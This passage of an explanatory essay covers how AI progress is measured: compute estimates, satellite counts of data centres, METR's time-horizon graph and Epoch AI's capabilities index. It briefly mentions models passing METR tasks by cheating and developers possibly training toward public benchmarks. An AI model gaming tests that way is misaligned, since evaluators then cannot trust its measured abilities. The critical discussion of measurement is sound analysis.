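Scores rose in 2024 largely because companies prepared their own reports for the index, and several revealed their training compute for the first time. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues made the test stricter and left only nine of the 100 items the same. But the items on compute changed little, and training compute was still among the topics companies disclosed least. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its 2024 model but gave no figure for the next one.

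The companies nearest the frontier disclosed almost nothing about how they built their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each at most 3 of the 34 points for data, compute and methods. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. IBM's 95 points show that a company can disclose nearly everything, but IBM does not compete for the largest training runs.

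Outsiders therefore have to estimate the compute of most leading models, and for some they may have too little information. Epoch AI's summary, which links to polling data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run a year after the model's release. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would by then have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either nobody had trained such a model, or nobody outside the companies could establish how much compute it took. The chart looks the same in both cases, so a real slowdown would be hard to recognise.

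### How gaps bend the line

Missing data can change the estimated growth rate even when actual compute growth stays the same. Suppose the largest model each year from 2020 to 2026 uses five times as much compute as the previous year's. From 2024 on, developers withhold the details, and the largest model that outsiders can estimate uses only a tenth as much compute as the actual largest model. A straight line fitted to the seven points on a logarithmic axis then gives growth of 3.1-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a doubling time of 7.5 months instead of 5.2.

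When a developer does not report its chips or training time, Epoch AI may fill the gap with values from typical runs. The resulting estimate is likely to be close to the existing trend even if the real figure was far from it.

The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI found that compute grew 4.1-fold a year for all notable models since 2010, 5.3-fold for frontier models over the same period, and 9.5-fold for notable language models since mid-2017. Language models grew fastest because they started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. The largest caught up in about 2020, and their growth then slowed to fivefold a year. Frontier growth after 2018 was 3.3-fold a year with AlphaGo Master and its successor AlphaGo Zero included, and 4.2-fold without them.

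Epoch AI checked its trend by projecting four- to fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 to March 2023. This predicted that the largest model would be trained with between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, in line with the estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The agreement is encouraging, but the GPT-4 estimate is one of the least certain in the database.

These problems carry over to forecasts that use the database. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2028, with a median of 81, and lists selection effects in the underlying data among its limitations.

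### Counting chips and photographing data centres

Some evidence doesn't depend on developers' consent. Chip makers report revenue to their investors, and a large data centre needs land, permits and so much cooling equipment that the equipment is visible in satellite images.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. Epoch AI converts the totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Most of the 90% intervals extend only about 1.5-fold in either direction, far less than for a training run labelled Speculative. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, because the company has disclosed sales of its main chips, and the Amazon figures are the least reliable.

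Trade records can reveal chips that buyers may have wanted to hide. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

However, chip sales are a poor guide to training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as recommending products and generating images.

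Satellite images show where some of the chips are. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation:

power for computing = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for other equipment)

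An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers with two fans each, every fan 5.5 metres across. Using the model, this gives an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow stated in a permit. The second step, converting power into a number of chips, depends on the chip type. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,450 with its share of the other equipment, so 100 megawatts could run about 69,000 of them. Epoch AI often has to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying in the previous quarter.

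The cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, although staff had tuned the model on the same cases. Occasionally an estimate is far off. Staff once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Two Epoch AI pages list Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the AI data centre with the most computing power, but the figure is 1.1 million H100-equivalents on one page and 1.5 million on the other.

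Images are more dependable for checking what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures" or "complete". At xAI's first Colossus site, aerial photographs from the same spring showed 35 gas turbines where the company had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines.

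Lennart Heim, who worked on the 2022 paper with Sevilla, and Konstantin Pilz were more sceptical in late 2024. They argued that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. The Federation's author, who had helped to build Epoch AI's database, accepted that satellite images can't show chips but thought they could be used to estimate capacity broadly. Epoch AI's results support this view for power, but counting chips still requires knowing what the owner bought.

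Estimating computing capacity from images of data centres is more like estimating a country's emissions from its fuel purchases than like sampling the air. As with air sampling, outsiders need no permission to photograph a site, and anyone who buys the same image can repeat the count. But Keeling's analyser responded to carbon dioxide itself, whereas an analyst who counts fans has to infer heat, then power, then chips, then operations. Wind also mixes carbon dioxide so thoroughly that measurements from one mountain can represent much of a hemisphere. Data centres have to be found one at a time, and Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

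Even a complete count would give only the capacity for training. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in five to seven days. Outsiders can't tell from the fans whether the owner is using it to train a far larger model, train many small ones or answer customers' questions. Often they don't even know who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists Google DeepMind as that site's user, but marks this as speculative.

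### Compute that the training figure misses

Training compute is also a less complete measure of a model than it was in 2020, because developers now use more computation for reinforcement learning and for running the finished model.

In reinforcement learning, the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token covers only the tokens the model learns from. Generating its attempts takes about 2 more operations per parameter for each token. If the developer uses only a quarter of the attempts for learning, the average is 2 + 6/4 = 3.5 operations per parameter for each token generated. Applying the usual rule to the tokens the model learned from would give only 1.5, less than half of that. The hardware method avoids this error, but its usual utilisation figures may be too high, since generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory.

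Epoch AI also records fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, in a separate column. Whether reinforcement learning counts toward the main compute figure can therefore depend on how a developer describes its training.

Computation at the time of use adds to what a model can do. A model can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and a longer chain often gives a better answer. A single point on the training-compute chart can therefore represent several levels of performance. This reasoning can also take a lot of compute. If a model of GPT-3's size wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning for every answer, 90 million answers would take as much compute as its training.

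Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is a better measure of this capacity than a count of operations because it also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

The compute figure for a finished model also leaves out earlier experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies use a lot of compute to find out which training methods work best before they commit to a long run. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that it lacked improvements other companies had found through such experiments.

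Total spending on compute includes all of this work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and says spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But these totals include both training and serving customers, so they can rise quickly in a year when no company trains a larger model.

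## METR's time-horizon graph

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit founded in Berkeley, California, in 2023, measures what finished models can do, whereas training compute measures what developers put into them. The vertical axis of METR's graph shows each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR can estimate this without knowing a model's size, data or hardware, so developers' secrecy about compute doesn't affect the estimate.

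### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. They needed tasks of very different lengths, because the oldest models could do only the simplest ones, so they combined three collections:

- SWAA has 66 single steps of software work that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files.
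- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take from 1 minute to about 30 hours. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data between two formats takes 56.
- RE-Bench has 7 research problems in machine learning, each rated at 8 hours.

METR staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks, and skilled contractors with about five years' experience did most of the others. Together they made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is less sensitive than the ordinary mean to one very slow time. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timing.

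Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with tools for running code. A program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

The values of h and β are those that best fit the model's successes and failures. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When the task length equals h, the bracketed ratio is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

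Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes, the longest in the March 2025 paper. Its curve crossed 80% at about 15 minutes. These two figures imply that β was close to 1, so the chance of success was roughly 59 / (59 + task length in minutes):

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

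The real results were less smooth than the curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but never on the six tasks of two to four hours. The curve gives about 40% at 90 minutes and 25% at three hours. The model's 59-minute horizon therefore summarises its performance across the whole collection of tasks and does not mark a length at which it begins to fail.

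Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon, on a logarithmic axis, against its release date and fitted a straight line. The doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, and reported a doubling time of 207 days. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds.

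METR trusted the slope more than any single point. An unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon, raising the line without changing its slope. The slope also matters more for forecasts. Starting from a horizon of 39 minutes in late 2024, the seven-month trend would reach a month of work (167 hours) in about 4.8 years. If the true horizon was half as long, that date would be only 0.6 years later, but if the true doubling time was twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

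### A faster trend, then the end of the scale

METR (2026) released a revised version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could get a passing score by cheating. It then re-tested 14 models.

| | Original | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
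| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to keep the old estimates for the models before GPT-4. Part of the faster recent trend comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. But the original tasks also showed a much shorter doubling time from 2024, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration.

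By then the best models were close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) reported that METR first put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at more than 14 hours. In March METR corrected a fitting mistake that had flattened all the curves, and the figure fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do most of the tasks.

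METR last added a model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to the graph on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May 2026. On the same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, treat that point as the end of the series. The tasks therefore no longer measure the newest models.

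Longer tasks would extend the scale, but they are expensive. Timing three people on one 167-hour task, at the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid for HCAST, would cost $25,000 to $50,000 before bonuses and failed attempts. Most projects of that length also involve working with other people, and none of METR's tasks do.

### Whether the tasks and the timings are realistic

Nathan Witkin, the harshest critic, argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph has too many faults to support any meaningful conclusions. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own papers.

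Witkin first objects that the tasks are artificial. A program must be able to grade them, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment rarely changes while the model works. Kwa and colleagues had scored the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. The average score was 3.2 and the maximum was 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. No model they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

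METR replies that success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is good evidence that moderate messiness doesn't slow the trend, but it doesn't show whether the trend holds for work much messier than any task in the collection. METR has since found further reasons for caution, including a March 2026 finding, described in its *Notes*, that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

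Time horizons can be very different for other kinds of work. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa wrote that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

Witkin's more serious objection is to the human timings. METR recruited about 140 engineers for HCAST, mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and got roughly three successful timings per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, and Witkin argues that most of them had little chance of winning the bonuses for speed. METR's own check suggests that the recorded times are longer than people who know the work would need. On five real problems in METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

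METR accepts that its human task times fit a new employee or a freelancer better than an experienced insider, who might finish a "five-hour" task in one hour. Kwa and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the trend, because multiplying every task's time by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Witkin answers that the factor probably varies, since knowing the field may save far more time on a long task than on a short one. METR's confidence intervals don't cover this error, because they are calculated as if the human times were exact.

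To estimate roughly how much errors in task length could matter, suppose METR's recorded lengths are right for short tasks but five times too long for long ones. The rise from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes would shrink from 11.7 doublings to 9.4. The long-run trend would still hold, but its doubling time would be nearly nine months instead of seven.

The recent acceleration might disappear under the same correction. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. The correction would reduce this to 4.2 doublings and lengthen the doubling time since 2023 from 131 days to about 200, no faster than the long-run trend. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a similar concern, because the human completion times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates.

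### Few long tasks and many possible curves

During 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in that range. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The tasks' topics were public, and most were machine-learning problems or cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to, since AI companies want to sell these skills anyway.

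The post also suspected that the straight line was almost a by-product of the logistic formula. A METR employee replied by fitting other curves, which still gave exponential growth. According to the employee, this is because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length and models' raw scores on them have risen at a steady rate. This answers the objection about the formula, but it doesn't establish whether equal steps in time horizon are equal steps in ability.

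Some of the tasks may also have been in the models' training data. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used, and about a third of those 35 had public solutions. METR later counted about 15% of the tasks in its enlarged collection as public. In a March note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry left out the public tasks and found that most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, mainly because it had done very well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

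Barry also tried other changes that seemed about as defensible as METR's own choices. For Claude Opus 4.6 the results were:

| Change to the calculation | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Use the same β for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
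| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row was a test of the formula, not a serious proposal. Perversely, the model's horizon gets shorter even though it does better on easy tasks. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when a strong model fails a few of them, the best fit is a flatter curve. A flatter curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, which lengthens the estimated horizon, and there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to correct it.

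The recorded times need adjusting for errors because the longest ones are likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are. Barry estimated that one person's time on a task is within a factor of about three of the task's true length in 80% of cases. He stressed that the size of the adjustment was very uncertain.

Among the methods Barry tried, using the same β for every model best predicted results on unseen tasks. Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting the shared curve bend. Their change mostly affected the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and they did not dispute that growth had been exponential.

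The range in the table is a little over one doubling, or about five months of progress at the rate since 2023. These choices have little effect on a seven-year trend, but they matter a great deal when comparing a new model with the previous one. METR considers the choice of tasks an even bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

### The best-known chart in AI

Most readers of the graph have been interested in its latest data point. The New York Times published an article about the graph in April 2026, which The Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). The article compares the graph with Moore's law and describes it as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. OpenAI and Anthropic had competed for the longest time horizon, and the article says it is perhaps only a slight exaggeration that the graph was holding up the world's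 stock markets. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that METR had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line".

Optimists cited the graph as evidence that machines would soon do most skilled work, and people worried about AI cited it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. METR's staff have repeatedly warned against drawing such strong conclusions from it. Sydney Von Arx, a member of its technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways".

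A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and a model that succeeds at them is usually several times faster. The most common mistake is to think that the model can work alone for two hours. The model's success rate also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

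METR's January note adds that an employer can't safely hand a model every task shorter than its horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure a horizon at 99% reliability, which would take about 300 varied tasks of each length and almost no marking errors. Kwa also saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. At the time, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

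METR's other research gave a further reason not to equate long horizons with useful work. In a randomised trial published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. By early 2026, METR estimated that the tools probably did make programmers about 20% faster. That improvement is far smaller than the growth in time horizons over the same period.

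### How far it resembles the Keeling curve

Like Keeling's record, the graph is easy to cite because it is one rising line, and until May 2026 METR added new points every few months. Hours of work also mean more to most people than FLOP or loss. METR doesn't sell AI models, although it relies on the companies that do for some of its access to them. It publishes its data and code, so Nguyen and Fithian could redo the estimates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes the clarity of the trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. That seems right, but METR may be measuring something narrower than general ability, because developers train their models heavily on these kinds of task.

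A time horizon is also a much less direct measurement than Keeling's readings were, because it depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it paid to do them and what curve it fitted. NOAA kept measuring the same quantity when it changed instruments, but METR said that its new tasks had slightly changed what it was estimating. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half as a result.

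The record also has gaps. METR tests the models it has time for and warns readers not to treat the graph as a complete list of the most capable ones. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, it had no time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

The biggest practical difference is that METR ran out of hard enough tasks. The analyser at Mauna Loa works as well at 430 ppm of carbon dioxide as it did at 313, but a set of tasks stops being useful once models can do nearly all of them. As time horizons rise steadily, METR needs tasks twice as long every few months, and people to spend twice as long doing them.

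## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the search for a single measure

METR's graph stopped in 2026 because its tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. Most benchmarks reach that point sooner. In May 2025, for example, François Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. If Keeling's analyser had gone off its scale after eighteen months, it would have recorded a rise in carbon dioxide of one or two parts per million.

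A benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score close to zero or, once it is saturated, close to 100%. For example, OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both fail every question in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Tracking capabilities over a long period therefore requires combining several benchmarks.

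*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) sets out a method for combining results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anson Ho, one of the paper's five researchers, had also led the 2024 study of algorithmic progress. Google DeepMind, whose models appear on the index, funded the research and provided two of the researchers.

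### How the index joins benchmarks

The method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who answered different questions. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the formula for a model's score is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores climb as capability passes that point.

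Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and scored 86%, while model B has taken only a hard test and scored 54%. A third model has taken both, scoring 95% on the easy test and 14% on the hard one. To keep the example simple, let both tests have a slope of 3. Rearranging the formula gives:

C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

The third model is 0.98 units above the easy test and 0.61 below the hard one, so the hard test is about 1.6 units more difficult. Model A is 0.61 above the easy test. Model B is 0.05 above the hard test, which puts it about 1.64 above the easy one. B is therefore about one unit more capable than A, even though it scored lower and the two never took the same test.

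That is close to the gap that Ho and colleagues estimated between GPT-4, at 1.60, and GPT-5, at 2.65. The same gap looks very different from one test to another. With a slope of 3, the formula predicts:

| Difficulty of the test | Capability 1.60 | Capability 2.65 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86% | 99% | 13 |
| 2.1 | 18% | 84% | 66 |
| 2.6 | 5% | 54% | 49 |
| 4.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 2 |

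With real data, nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance. Ho and colleagues used a program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in the results is not an assumption of the method.

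The zero and unit of the scores are also arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

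### How much one number can hold

A single number describes models surprisingly well. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, much as people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the rest.

The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues cite a related analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to the index, and Burnham named the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

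These differences can change which model comes first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software tests alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. An index with more software benchmarks could have put Fable 5.1 first overall.

Developers might also train specifically for well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked this by fitting the model separately to recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported and to ones they had not. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress, and splitting the benchmarks at random often produced a difference as large. This is reassuring, but the check would not detect a developer training heavily for coding and mathematics in general, because that would raise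 its scores in both groups.

Any mistakes in the tests also affect the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI, in its latest reviews, verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and could not judge four others because too little information about them had been published.

### Six points a year, then fourteen

The record score has risen at two rates. The line Epoch AI fitted to record-setting models without a reasoning stage, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6 points a year. Its line for record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, rises 14 points a year. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

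| Model | Release | Type | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Non-reasoning | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Reasoning | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The newest models are ahead of the faster line. Data from the start of September 2026 gave a projected record of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 174. At 14 points a year, that score came about five months early. They mention AI's growing role in AI research as a possible reason for faster progress, but note that Fable 5.2 is only one data point.

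Unlike a reading from Mauna Loa, an old ECI score can change when new data arrive, because every fit re-estimates all the models together. The score of 166 that Lee reported for GPT-6 Astra had become 169 by November. Epoch AI had also changed its statistical method by then. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version with better-justified uncertainty ranges that also allows direct comparisons between models. For instance, it gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

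### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning code

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

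WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and one straight line fitted it best. Models get five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

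The date of the change is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend to data from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope rose from about 8 points a year to 15. The best estimate for the date of the bend was 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, which ends before the first reasoning model was released.

This seems to count against the view that reasoning models caused the acceleration, but the fitting method could explain it. If scores jump suddenly, a fitted line that can change slope but not jump has to steepen before the jump occurs. Epoch AI's two separate trend lines, extended backwards, would cross in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out.

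Ho and colleagues had found that progress accelerated at about the same time, to 1.95 times its earlier pace. They also tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time. The evidence for the 2024 acceleration therefore depends mainly on whether different measures agree and how independent they are.

### What an index point means

Even a perfectly fitted trend has a rate only if its units represent the same amount at every point on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. Gregory Lewis wrote the essay as a contractor with the research organisation Forethought.

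Carbon dioxide concentrations in parts per million can be compared by ratio and by difference. Air at 420 ppm has twice the concentration of air at 210 ppm, and a rise of 10 ppm means 10 more molecules per million whatever the starting level. Index scores can't be compared by ratio, because the ratio depends on the scale. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but on Ho and colleagues' original scale the same two models score 2.65 and 1.81, a difference of 46%. Celsius has the same limitation, since 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

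Differences in Celsius are still meaningful, and Epoch AI treats differences in index scores the same way. It calls absolute scores meaningless but says the scale is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. On a linear scale, a change in the slope of scores over time means that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about do not necessarily rise at the same rate as the index.

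Lewis replies that the size of each gain depends on the curve the researchers chose. If five successive models score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% on one test, the S-shaped curve implies that each is more capable than the last by the same amount. If the score instead rises in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%, the gains are 23, 15, 7 and 3 points, and progress seems to be slowing. Ho and colleagues tried the straight-line version on their full dataset, and it fitted the data as well as the S-shaped curve did.

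With many overlapping tests, the choice of curve makes less difference than this example suggests. Lewis calls it a fairly minor issue, because the chart looks much the same even with each model's rank in place of its score. But ranks would be a bad measure of speed, because a company that divided one large upgrade into a hundred small releases would raise the top rank by a hundred instead of one.

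Lewis's more serious objection is that the method assumes every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. It needs this assumption to separate improvements in models from changes in the tests, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for tests as different as multiple-choice exams and software projects. Without the assumption, the scores show only which model is better, not by how much.

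The effect of a unit of capability also depends on the benchmark. One more unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^α, where α is the benchmark's slope. That is about 20 for a slope of 3 and 2.7 for a slope of 1. Even if every benchmark had the same slope, so that a unit always multiplied the odds by the same factor, it would still measure success at answering test questions, which is not the same as being good at mathematics or programming.

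Education researchers have had this problem when linking school tests for different ages. The same children can appear to learn faster or slower as they get older, depending on how the tests are linked. These researchers have far better data, with hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

There has been one informal check of whether equal gains on the index are equally impressive. When Ho and colleagues included older data, GPT-5 scored about 1.0 unit above GPT-4, and GPT-4 about 0.6 above GPT-3, yet many people had been less impressed by GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that the sparse early data had misled them. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps simply come from the model's assumptions. People's impressions are weak evidence, but they don't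 support Epoch AI's claim.

### A straight line and an exponential from similar data

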